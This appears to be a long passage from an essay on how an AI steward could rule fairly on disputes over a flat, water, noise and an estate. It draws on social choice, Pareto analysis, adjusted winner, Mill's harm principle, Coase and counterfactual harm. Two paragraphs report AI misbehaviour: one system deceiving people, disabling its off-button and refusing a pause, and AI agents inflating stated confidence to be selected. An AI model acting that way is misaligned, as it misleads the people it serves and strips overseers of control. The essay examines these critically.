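The flat goes to Ivo. In this dispute the formula gives the flat to whoever has less to fall back on, and Ivo has one certain alternative while Jun has two. Jun's reported 90 and longer wait don't affect the result. Jun would get the flat if Jun's two alternatives together counted for less than one certain home. With ζ = 2, that happens when each has a probability below about 71 per cent, because 2 × 0.71² is roughly 1. So if Jun's "available" homes are really two applications with a 60 per cent chance each, Jun gets the flat.

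That sort of fact is easier to check than the 70 and the 90, because the steward can telephone two landlords. Heitzig and Potham also point out that capability has a natural range from 0 to 1, so nobody can become a "utility monster", someone whose reported utilities are so large that they claim everything.

However, the measure leaves out how much people care. It counts every goal equally, including goals the person would never pursue. In the noise dispute, the steward no longer uses the 60 and the 90, and instead has to list what Mia can't do when the building is quiet and what Noor can't do when it isn't. If it lists scales, sonatas and improvisation as separate goals for Mia but only "sleep" for Noor, Mia gains an advantage from how the list is written. The flat has a similar problem. If Ivo can't climb stairs and his other home is on the fourth floor, counting it as a full alternative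 badly understates his loss.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate choice of goals, or an inaccurate model of the world, could lead the system into "wishful thinking". They also expect it to deceive people in some situations. Suppose Ana and Ben would each save water only if they believed the other was saving it. A steward could falsely tell each of them that the other was, and both might end up able to do more. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between people's beliefs about one another and its own model of how they behave.

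The same reasoning leads the system to disable a button that would destroy it, and even to refuse a pause if people depend on it heavily enough. This is a serious defect in a steward that rules on disputes, because the people who lose under its rulings may have good reason to want it removed. The system might also gain power by accident, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased human power by their measure. That is reassuring only to the extent that the measure is right, and they say it will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. They therefore advise against fully maximising the measure and call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the approach fail.

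### Why people would misreport

So far the people in these disputes have told the truth, but many rules give them a reason to lie. Suppose the steward divides 100 units of water in proportion to what people say they can use. If Ana and Ben honestly report 100 and 40, Ben gets 100 × 40/140, or about 29 units. If he says 67 instead, he gets the full 40 he can use. If he says 100, he gets 50 and wastes 10, while Ana's share falls from about 71 to 50.

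Suppose Ivo's 70 for the flat is accurate but Jun's true value is 60. Jun wins by reporting 90, even though the steward meant to give the flat to whoever values it more. The power measure makes this lie useless, but Jun can still lie about the two other homes. If Jun conceals one, the applicants tie, and if Jun conceals both, Jun wins.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rule can remove the problem in general. It covers rules that choose one outcome from the rankings people report, where people may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes can win. The only such rules under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. A lottery that picks one person and follows that person's wishes also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores what everyone else wants.

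The theorem doesn't apply when one of its assumptions fails. With only two outcomes, people can vote honestly by majority, although Ivo and Jun would tie. Sometimes the steward also knows enough about what people could want to avoid the problem. For example, Ben wants up to 40 units of water and has no use for more. The steward can give each person what they ask for, up to half the supply, then offer any unclaimed part of one person's half to the other. Ben asks for 40 and gets it, Ana gets 60, and neither can do better by lying. Where using money is acceptable, charging people for the loss their report causes others can also keep them honest.

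### Making a lie cost something

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem for a robot that learns what several people want by watching them, then acts to maximise the sum of their benefits. People can mislead the robot by changing how they act. They can mislead a simple thermostat in the same way. In the household from earlier, three people want 21 degrees and two want 18. If the steward averages their settings, the result is 19.8. But if one of the two who want 18 sets the dial to 9, the average drops to 18.

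In a simulated grid world, Fickinger and colleagues found that whether a person benefited from honesty depended on who else was teaching the robot. When the other person's interests were similar, one simulated person did best by doing what they liked. When the interests were very different, the program found a misleading route that served that person better. A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020), showed that for a widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of working out a good lie does not protect against dishonesty.

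The July paper's remedy is to have people show their preferences by making choices they must live with. For example, a steward choosing a household's standing dinner order could first let each housemate pick the dinner for several evenings, then count each one's most frequent pick as a vote. A housemate who wants to mislead the steward would have to eat something other than their favorite on at least half of those evenings.

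Let C now stand for the most that the final decision could be worth to anyone, and let ε be the smallest amount by which anyone prefers their favourite to their next choice. Over T rounds, someone who lies successfully loses at least (T/2) × ε and gains at most C. Lying therefore can't leave them better off if T is greater than 2C/ε. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means more than 20 rounds each. Under this rule no one is a dictator, and there is no limit on how many dinners have a chance of winning.

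Even one demonstration reduces the incentive to lie. Suppose a voter values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters have split between the second and third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second option secures 0.4, so the voter gains by lying. But if the voter must also live once with the option they vote for, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, in this kind of vote, adding the demonstration reduces the share of possible preferences under which a voter gains by lying from a third to a ninth.

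The approach suits repeated, low-stakes decisions, such as those about dinner or the thermostat. It is much less useful for the flat, where a trial week matters little compared with ten years of living there. This follows from the condition, which requires more rounds of demonstration when the final prize is larger.

Honest demonstrations can also be uninformative. If Rosa picks the piano every time, the steward learns that it is her favourite but not whether she values it at 60 or 35. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which reveals the whole ranking. With M options, the ratio of the best achievable total utility to the robot's expected total grows no faster than √(M log M). This solves a good part of the honesty problem, but it assumes that each person's utilities add up to the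 same amount, as the heirs' 100 points do, and so settles in advance how to compare one person's utilities with another's.

### What has followed

Companies often train language models on the judgements of many people, called labellers, about which answers are better. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single labeller who tries to steer the result can, in the worst case, make the output of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, and so gains influence over everything else.

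Their second result is even less encouraging. With k labellers, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless.

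Kleine Buening and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating how much each labeller cares about each feature and taking the median across labellers, while allowing for errors in the estimates. The incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller supplies more data, but it doesn't vanish. In the thermostat example, the median of the five honest settings is 21, and it stays at 21 when one person lies by changing an 18 to a 9.

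The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. That may be roughly true of an answer's length and politeness, but not of Ana's and Ben's water, since each unit given to one is a unit less for the other. A median is also little help with only two people. The method is promising for adjusting a chatbot's style, but it doesn't transfer easily to disputes in which someone has to lose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of systems that learn rules for collective decisions, still lists strategic feedback among the unsolved problems.

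Giving each person an AI to report for them wouldn't necessarily make the reports more honest. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents reported their confidence again under different payoffs, while their answers, evidence and initial confidence stayed fixed. When selection depended on the report, stated confidence rose by 0.218 more than under a neutral request, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8 per cent of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. A scoring rule that penalised misplaced confidence cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed the cutoff.

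That penalty works because the answer eventually proves right or wrong, but nothing that happens later will show whether the flat was worth 90 to Jun. A steward can find out whether Jun had two other homes and penalise Jun for hiding them, so it has good reason to base its rulings on such facts where it can.

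## Checking whether the conflict is really zero-sum

A steward has to compare people's losses only if somebody has to lose. In many disputes nobody does, or nobody has to lose as much as they fear. So before it rules, the steward should look for a change that both parties would prefer.

### The Pareto criterion

Economists look for such changes with a test named after Vilfredo Pareto. A change passes if it leaves someone better off and no one worse off, which makes it a Pareto improvement. A situation is Pareto optimal if no possible change from it would pass. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguish these two uses of the test in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), available on Econlib. Each person's own preferences determine what is better for them, so the steward can apply the test without weighing one person's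 gain against another's loss.

It is easy to confuse a Pareto optimal outcome with a Pareto improvement. Suppose Rosa and Sam start with a half share in each item of the estate, which gives each of them 50 points. Giving everything to Rosa would be Pareto optimal, because any change from there would take something from her. But it would not be a Pareto improvement, because Sam would drop from 50 points to 0. A steward told only to reach a Pareto optimal outcome could follow that instruction by taking everything from Sam.

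A conflict is zero-sum only if no available outcome is a Pareto improvement on another, so whether it looks zero-sum to the steward depends on which outcomes the steward has thought of. If the only options in the noise dispute are practice at home and no practice, Mia and Noor are strictly opposed. Suppose the building also has a basement room where Mia could practice without Noor hearing, and that practicing there would be worth 55 to Mia.

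| Arrangement | Mia | Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at home | 60 | 0 |
| No practice | 0 | 90 |
| Practice in the basement | 55 | 90 |

Practising in the basement is a Pareto improvement on silence, because Mia gains 55 and Noor loses nothing, but not on practice at home, because Mia loses 5. If the figures are sums of money, Noor could pay Mia 20 a week to move downstairs. Mia would then have 75 and Noor 70, and both would be better off than with practice at home.

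This works only if Noor actually pays Mia. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed looser tests. Kaldor's approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that people who go uncompensated are still worse off, and that such tests tend to favour the rich, who can pay more. A steward that sends Mia downstairs because Noor could have paid her imposes a small loss on Mia. A steward should usually offer even a real Pareto improvement rather than impose it, because the Pareto criterion can conflict with people's rights over their private lives.

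### Dividing the estate

The estate looks like a contest in which each item that Rosa gets is one that Sam doesn't. But they care about different things, so they can trade. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised a procedure called adjusted winner that finds the trades. NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a website about the procedure, explains it with a divorcing couple, and the same steps work for the two heirs:

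1. **Give each item to whoever put more points on it.** Rosa gets the piano, worth 60 to her. Sam gets the car and the cabin, worth 30 + 50 = 80 to him.
2. **Work out which of the leader's items to move first.** Sam is ahead, so some of what he has must go to Rosa. For each of his items, divide his points by hers. The car gives 30/10 = 3 and the cabin gives 50/30, or about 1.67. The item with the lowest ratio moves first, which is the cabin.
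3. **Move just enough to make the totals equal.** If Rosa gets a share p of the cabin, she has 60 + 30p points and Sam has 30 + 50(1 − p). These are equal when 80p = 20, so p is a quarter.

Rosa gets the piano and a quarter of the cabin, and Sam gets the car and three quarters of the cabin. Each has 67.5 points, compared with 50 if they halved every item. A quarter of the cabin could mean thirteen weeks there a year.

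The order in the second step matters because it limits how many points Sam loses in making the heirs equal. He loses about 1.67 points for each point Rosa gains from the cabin, but 3 for each point she gains from the car. If the steward used the car instead, it would have to give Rosa half of it, and both heirs would end up with 65 points.

*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives a test for whether two people can both gain by trading. It takes an item that Sam holds some of and another that Rosa holds some of. One product is Rosa's value for Sam's item times Sam's value for Rosa's item, and the other is Sam's value for his own item times Rosa's value for hers. If the first product is larger, they can both gain by swapping. When each heir has half of everything, the products for Sam's half of the piano and Rosa's half of the car are 60 × 30 = 1,800 and 20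 × 10 = 200. If they swap those halves, Rosa gains 30 points and gives up 5, while Sam gains 15 and gives up 10, which leaves her with 75 points and him with 55.

After that swap, the heirs still share the cabin equally. Each tenth of it is worth 3 points to Rosa and 5 to Sam, so now one can gain only at the other's expense. The zero-sum part of their dispute was only about how to divide the cabin, and it was much smaller than the dispute they thought they had. The Pareto criterion gives no reason to prefer 67.5 points each to 75 for Rosa and 55 for Sam. Adjusted winner chooses 67.5 each because Brams and Taylor also wanted the totals to be equal.

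### What the procedure guarantees and assumes

Adjusted winner always gives a Pareto optimal division in which both people get the same number of points. The division is also envy-free, meaning neither person would prefer the other's share. Rosa and Sam, for example, each value the other's share at only 32.5 points. The procedure splits at most one item, and Aziz and colleagues proved that no other procedure with that limit always gives a Pareto optimal division with equal points. Someone who reports honestly gets at least half of their own points whatever the other person reports, although a well-informed person can sometimes get more by lying.

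These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- **The values add up.** The procedure treats the car and the cabin together as worth exactly the sum of the two. If Rosa can reach the cabin only by car, her quarter of it may be worth nothing to her.
- **Both people have an equal claim.** Each gets the same number of points to spend, so equal totals mean only that each heir got the same share, 67.5 per cent, of what they could have had.
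- **The heirs can share an item.** They were lucky that the procedure chose the cabin and not the piano.
- **There are only two people.** With more, the guarantees may be incompatible.

In *Adjusted Winner*, Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026) deal with the third problem by selling items instead of splitting them. Suppose Rosa and Sam can't bear to share the cabin, and selling it would bring in money worth 40 points to either of them. Rosa keeps the piano and takes 5 points' worth of the money, and Sam keeps the car and takes 35. Each ends up with 65, only slightly less than before. But a sale can't guarantee equality or freedom from envy, and some families would rather share a cabin than sell it.

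The problem is harder to get around with more people. Suppose three heirs are dividing a clock, a boat and a painting. The first values them at 40, 50 and 10 points, the second at 30, 40 and 30, and the third at 30, 30 and 40. The only Pareto optimal division that gives them equal points is the clock to the first heir, the boat to the second and the painting to the third, for 40 each. But the first heir would rather have the boat. *N-Person cake-cutting* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2011) gives a similar example in which three people divide a single varied good, such as land, and no division is efficient, equal and envy-free, however many cuts are allowed. A steward for a larger family has to decide whether to give up efficiency, equality or freedom from envy.

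It isn't clear how often people have used adjusted winner in practice. Aziz and colleagues mention divorce settlements, while *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) says it has been applied, at least theoretically, to divorces and international disputes. The method should still suit a steward, because it is simple enough for both heirs to check by hand.

### When every outcome passes

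The water dispute offers no such trades because there is only one good, and Ana and Ben both want more of it. The Pareto criterion rules out an even split, since Ben can use only 40 of his 50 units and the other 10 would help Ana. It also rules out leaving water in the tank. But every division that gives Ben between 0 and 40 units and Ana the rest is Pareto optimal, including the one that gives Ana all 100.

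Buchanan and Tullock give the example of three road projects that share a fixed grant. Every division that wastes none of the money is Pareto optimal, even one that gives everything to two of the projects. A steward can therefore use Pareto optimality to check whether any shared gains remain, but not to decide what to do once there are none.

In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains how economists came to rely on so weak a test. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing different people's utilities had no scientific basis, which left them with little more than the Pareto criterion. In Sen's words, it "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues". That is a serious gap for a steward, because people who bring it a dispute are usually arguing about distribution.

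### Requiring everyone's consent

A cautious designer might respond by having the steward change nothing unless everyone agrees. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock connect this rule with the Pareto criterion. If people are the judges of their own interests, the only sure evidence that a change harms nobody is that nobody objects to it. But they note that economists who use the criterion normally withhold judgment on changes that fail it, rather than condemning them. A steward that requires consent goes much further by blocking those changes.

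Such a rule protects whatever is already happening, as the earlier example of Mia and Noor showed. The effect is easier to measure with water. If Ana draws all 100 units today, every unit for Ben is one less for her, so she refuses and Ben gets nothing. If Ana starts with 60 units and Ben with 40, Ben refuses any cut and keeps his 40. With the same people and the same needs, the rule gives Ben either all the water he can use or none, depending only on who was drawing water when the steward was installed.

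*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) gives a harsher example, in which strict consent lets a person keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child goes unfed. Rae also argues that a universal right of consent is impossible. Ben never consented to the present arrangement, and leaving it in place is also a decision about his water. If every outcome needed both neighbours' agreement, including no change, the steward would have no permitted option.

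Buchanan and Tullock don't recommend unanimity for every decision, because bargaining until everyone agrees can take a long time and each person has a reason to hold out for more. They argue that people who don't yet know which side of future disputes they will be on might unanimously accept a rule that sometimes overrides them. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected, in a passage quoted in Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, that this argument makes particular decisions look unanimous when some people plainly win at others' expense. He called the result "a fallacious support for the status quo".

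Rothbard has a point, since agreeing to a procedure is not the same as agreeing to each ruling. Still, as with housing standards, a procedure that people accept before a dispute seems a better basis for a steward than a permanent veto.

### Can an AI mediator find the shared gains?

People in a dispute often miss trades that would help them both, partly because they are angry. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested whether an AI could help. In the study, 164 people each played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other, and the two could negotiate over a refund, the reviews and apologies.

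Each seller first spread 100 points over these issues, much as Rosa and Sam did with the estate. The buyer always put 57 on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its own review posted. A seller who cared more about that review than about the money could give a refund in exchange for the buyer removing the review, and both would gain. Hale and Gratch scored the room for such trades from 0, when the two sides had the same priorities, to 1, when their priorities didn't overlap. Rosa and Sam's dispute would score about 0.28.

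An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were 50 novices recruited online. The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5 from August 2025, a smaller one to decide when to step in and a larger one to write the messages. Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' points.

The AI mediator calmed sellers a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in their messages averaged 0.24 just before it spoke and 0.18 just after. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly when human mediators spoke, or at the moments in unmediated disputes when the AI would have spoken. Another language model rated the emotions. Its ratings agreed moderately well with human judgements of anger, but hardly at all with judgements of fear or sadness, so the result is best read as being about anger.

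The evidence on joint gains is weaker. As the room for trades grew, the two sides' combined points rose more with the AI mediator than with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against a cutoff of 0.05). The difference in the sellers' own points was significant. The AI suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, whose suggestions were often as vague as telling both sides to compromise. Yet someone still walked away in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

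So an AI mediator is promising, at least compared with an untrained person. The experiment doesn't show how it would compare with a professional, or how it would do when both parties are human. The mediators also knew what each side cared about and how much, which a steward often doesn't.

Mediation is also harder for a steward that will make the ruling if the talks fail. Hale and Gratch stress that a mediator should leave the parties free to reach their own settlement. If the steward suggests that Rosa give up part of the cabin, she may take this as a hint of what it will decide if she refuses. It would be safer to have one system look for trades and another make the ruling, and to keep the first from telling the second which offers each party rejected.

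### Would more wealth end the conflict?

A mediator looks for shared gains in what people already have. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) argues that AI could make far more conflicts solvable by enormously increasing total resources. When resources are fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss. But if they are about to grow a thousandfold, both sides can become vastly richer, and fighting over exact shares puts those gains at risk.

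Drexler assumes that people value resources roughly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is worth about the same. The table applies this to someone who has half of everything now and can either accept half of the future total or try to seize nine tenths of it. The last column gives the chance of failure above which the attempt isn't worth making, assuming failure leaves both sides with what they have today.

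| Future total | Doublings from accepting half | Doublings from seizing nine tenths | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 0 | 0.85 | almost any |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.58 | 1.43 | 59% |
| 1,000 times as large | 9.97 | 10.81 | 8% |

The larger share is worth an extra 0.85 doublings in every row, but the rows differ in how much a person stands to lose by fighting for it. If the fight could also destroy what they already have, even an 8 per cent risk would be too high. Drexler adds that the logarithmic scale probably overstates the temptation to fight, because most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

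Sharing can also produce such gains. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical group whose members each get a utility of 1 from spending their resources on something only they value. If they all agree to fund something everyone values instead, each gets a utility of 1,000. This works only if they have some aim in common.

The water supply would need to grow by much less than a thousandfold to settle the dispute. Ana and Ben together want 140 units, so 40 more would be enough. More accessible flats would probably satisfy both Ivo and Jun, and good soundproofing would let Mia play while Noor slept. When a steward can provide more of what people are competing for at reasonable cost, it should usually do that before working out who deserves more.

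Some things people want don't become more plentiful as people get richer. Only one person can be the best-paid in an office, however high the salaries. If the cabin stands on the only plot beside a lake, becoming millionaires only lets Rosa and Sam bid more for it. Drexler accepts that competition for status limits the argument, though very high living standards for everyone might make that competition less bitter. Drexler also concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

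That last exception matters a great deal for a steward concerned with autonomy. If Sam wants the final say over how Rosa lives, no amount of money can give it to him and also leave it with her. Similarly, a parent and an adult child can disagree about who decides on the child's marriage however rich the family is.

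## Applying the harm principle

John Stuart Mill would have refused Sam the final say over Rosa's life. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) argued that society may force an adult to do something, or to stop, only in order to prevent harm to others. The person's own good isn't a sufficient reason, so other people may argue, warn or plead, but not compel.

Mill was writing about governments and public opinion. A steward can also compel people, for instance by locking a door or cutting the power to a loudspeaker, so the principle applies to it fairly directly.

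### The principle as a procedure

A steward could apply Mill's principle to a complaint in five steps:

1. Identify the act. "Mia is inconsiderate" is too vague to rule on, but "Mia practises from seven to nine" is not.
2. Identify who the act affects. Mill counted direct effects, because almost anything a person does reaches somebody eventually. He would not punish a man merely for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty.
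3. Choose the baseline, which is the situation to measure the loss against. Noor loses 90 a week compared with a quiet building, and nothing compared with a building where Mia already plays every evening.
4. Decide what kind of loss it is. Mill did not count distaste, however strong. The loss has to affect an interest that the law or common understanding ought to treat as a right.
5. Check for consent. If Noor took her flat at a lower rent because she knew about the practice, she has much less to complain about. Consent doesn't count if someone forced or deceived her.

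If a complaint passes all five steps, the steward may interfere but does not have to. Mill warned that interference can do more damage than it prevents. Enforcing quiet hours might do so, for example, if the steward had to put a microphone in every room.

Mill limited the principle to adults who can manage their own affairs, so it gives little guidance about the toddler in Miller's household or the grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. He also thought people can harm others by doing nothing, though he wanted much more caution before anyone compels them to act. The principle would therefore cover the simulated assistant that left a bystander trapped in a corner, but only as an exception that somebody would have to justify.

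Most of the difficulty is in the third and fourth steps, where Mill gives the least help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* points out that he never gave a general definition of harm. He seems to have expected readers to recognise harm without one.

### What makes a loss wrongful

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) defines a harm as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful conduct, meaning conduct that violates a right. Elsewhere Feinberg observed that bad luck can block an interest but only people can "invade" one. An earthquake that destroys Noor's flat is therefore a disaster for her, but it isn't a harm in the sense used here.

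The practice clearly sets back Noor's interest in sleep. To call it a harm, the steward also has to know whether she has a right to quiet at eight in the evening. The building's rules might settle that. If they don't, Feinberg's definition can't settle it either, because it takes people's rights as given.

Feinberg knew this. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes him calling the principle "a mere empty receptacle" until someone adds moral content. He added fifteen maxims, including that trivial losses don't count and that a normally harmless act doesn't become harmful just because it sets back an abnormally vulnerable person. If Noor needs quiet because her hearing is unusually sensitive, the maxim about vulnerability counts against her, even though her need may be greater than anyone else's.

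Different things can count as harm under different moral theories. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people also harm others by failing to give them what they are due. He thought governments owe their citizens an adequate range of valuable options, so in his view a government that doesn't provide them harms its citizens. Mill's followers usually cite the harm principle to argue that governments should stay out of such matters.

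Tahzib concludes that the harm principle explains almost nothing about what rights people have, and is shorthand for whichever theory of rights lies behind it. This seems right about hard cases. A designer who tells a steward to prevent harm must still give it a list of rights, and those rights must be compossible, meaning that everyone's can be respected at once. A list that gives Mia a right to play whenever she likes and Noor a right to silence only restates their dispute.

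### Losing the flat

Suppose the steward gives the accessible flat to Ivo. Jun loses something Jun rated at 90. This loss should not count as a harm, even though Jun never agreed to it, because otherwise nobody could win anything that someone else wanted without harming that person.

Mill dealt with this by making an exception for competition. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, but Mill thought the losers have no right to be spared it. He thought society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. In Feinberg's terms, Jun has suffered a setback but no harm, because nobody violated Jun's rights. The same would be true of Ivo if Jun got the flat. The harm principle therefore permits either ruling and doesn't help the steward choose between them.

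The harm principle rules out some ways of winning. If Jun got the flat by concealing the two other homes, Jun committed fraud and Ivo has a legitimate complaint.

Mill defended the exception because he thought everyone benefits when people can pursue their aims without worrying about disappointed rivals. That argument is good for shops and examinations, where competition rewards effort, but weak for accessible housing, since nobody benefits if people who can't climb stairs compete harder for a flat. A better defence of the exception here is that there is only one flat and neither applicant has a right to more than fair consideration.

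Even that changes once the housing office publishes a rule. If the rule gives the flat to whoever has waited longest, Jun has a right to it, and a steward that gives it to Ivo wrongs Jun. If Raz's theory is correct and Ivo's only other home is up four flights of stairs, refusing Ivo the flat might be the harmful choice.

The harm principle is hard to apply to the water and the estate because harm in both cases depends on what each person already had a right to. When Ana draws all 100 units, she harms Ben only if some of that water was already his. When Rosa gets the piano, Sam is harmed only if he had a right to it, or to something in return.

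### Coase and the noise dispute

The noise dispute looks better suited to Mill's principle, because Mia's practice causes Noor's loss. The economist Ronald Coase rejected this way of seeing such cases in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that harm is reciprocal because protecting one party means harming the other. Noor loses her quiet when Mia practices, but Mia would lose her practice if she had to keep silent. The steward has to decide which of them may harm the other. Coase ends this passage by writing that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

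Coase then asked what difference the law makes. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it is worth more to him than the damage. If bargaining costs nothing, the law determines who pays but doesn't affect the size of the herd.

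The same reasoning works for Mia and Noor if their figures are weekly sums of money and the only choices are practice at home and no practice. Suppose Mia has the right to play. Noor would pay up to 90 for quiet, and Mia would accept anything above 60. If they settle on 75, Mia gets 75 for giving up practice worth 60 to her, and Noor pays 75 for quiet worth 90 to her, so each gains 15. Now suppose Noor has the right to quiet. She would want at least 90 to give it up, and Mia won't pay more than 60, so they make no deal.

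The evening is quiet either way, but Noor is 75 a week worse off if the right belongs to Mia, so she will care who holds it. A steward that looks only at the total will be indifferent, because the two women's gains add up to 90 in both cases.

The result also depends on Noor having the money. Suppose she can spend only 20 a week but still wouldn't give up her quiet for less than 90.

| Who has the right | What Noor can spend | What happens | Mia gets | Noor gets |
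|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 75 or more | Quiet, and Noor pays 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Noor | 75 or more | Quiet, and nobody pays | 0 | 90 |
| Mia | 20 | Practice | 60 | 0 |
| Noor | 20 | Quiet, and nobody pays | 0 | 90 |

Noor has 20 to spend, which is less than Mia would accept, so the freedom to buy her evenings back is of little use to her. Whoever assigns the right therefore also decides whether the building is quiet. Mill made a similar point about taxes on alcohol, observing that every increase in cost is a prohibition for people who can't afford it.

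Coase thought that bargaining has costs in practice, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The deal between Mia and Noor creates a gain of only 30 a week, so if arranging it cost more than that, they wouldn't make the deal and the practice would continue. When smoke from a factory affects a vast number of people, the costs can be too high for any deal. A steward could help by drafting the agreement and monitoring it cheaply, but this wouldn't give Noor any more money.

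Coase also conceded that a rancher might enlarge his herd just to be paid for reducing it. He thought this manoeuvring before the bargain would not affect the final number of cattle. Even if he was right, it would affect how much the farmer paid. If a steward always gives the right to the person making the noise, people who would otherwise be quiet have a reason to make noise so that they can be paid to stop.

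Coase's argument shows that a steward can't identify the wrongdoer just by asking whose act caused the loss. The argument is much less convincing about violence. Stopping a man from beating his neighbour frustrates something he wants, but nobody needs to know how much he enjoys it before stopping him, because the neighbour has a right not to be beaten. The fact that preventing harm to one person harms another should trouble a steward only when their rights are unclear, as they are in the noise dispute.

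### Making harm computable

For an AI system to avoid harm, somebody has to define it in a form that the system can calculate. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made an early attempt. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the AI had taken some default action:

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

When the outcome is uncertain, the formula averages the harm over the possibilities. A gain in one possible case doesn't cancel a harm in another, because each gain counts as zero harm.

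Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive, so a system that considers only survival would rate them equally. If the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody. The second harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the first treatment.

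A designer can make a system avoid harm by having it maximise utility minus λ × harm, where a larger λ makes the system more averse to harm. In a model of dosing for an antipsychotic drug, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could reduce harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the drug's effect.

Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, an AI can add a guaranteed $10 to Alice's uncertain investment return. An AI that avoids variation in the return never adds the $10. It may shrink or cancel her investment instead, depending on how strongly it avoids variation. An AI that avoids harm never reduces her expected return, because it doesn't treat ordinary market losses as losses it caused.

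All this depends on the default. Richens and colleagues define harm for one user, but a steward could extend their formula to Mia and Noor by adding their utilities and subtracting the harm to each. With λ = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Default | Score for practice | Score for quiet | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 60 − 0 = 60 | 90 − 60 = 30 | Practice |
| Quiet | 60 − 90 = −30 | 90 − 0 = 90 | Quiet |

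The default never counts as harmful, because the formula compares it with itself. A steward that is averse enough to harm will therefore keep to whatever default its designer chose. In this dispute, the steward chooses quiet under both defaults only if λ is below one half. For a medicine, Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo or standard clinical practice as the default. Neighbours rarely have a default so widely accepted, and bargaining theorists face the same difficulty when choosing a starting point.

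*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of utility. On its definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. People can disagree about the level, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows what the disagreement is about. The practice harms Noor if her default is a quiet evening, worth 90 to her, but not if it is an ordinary noisy evening, worth 0. The definition makes the dispute clearer, but someone still has to decide which default applies.

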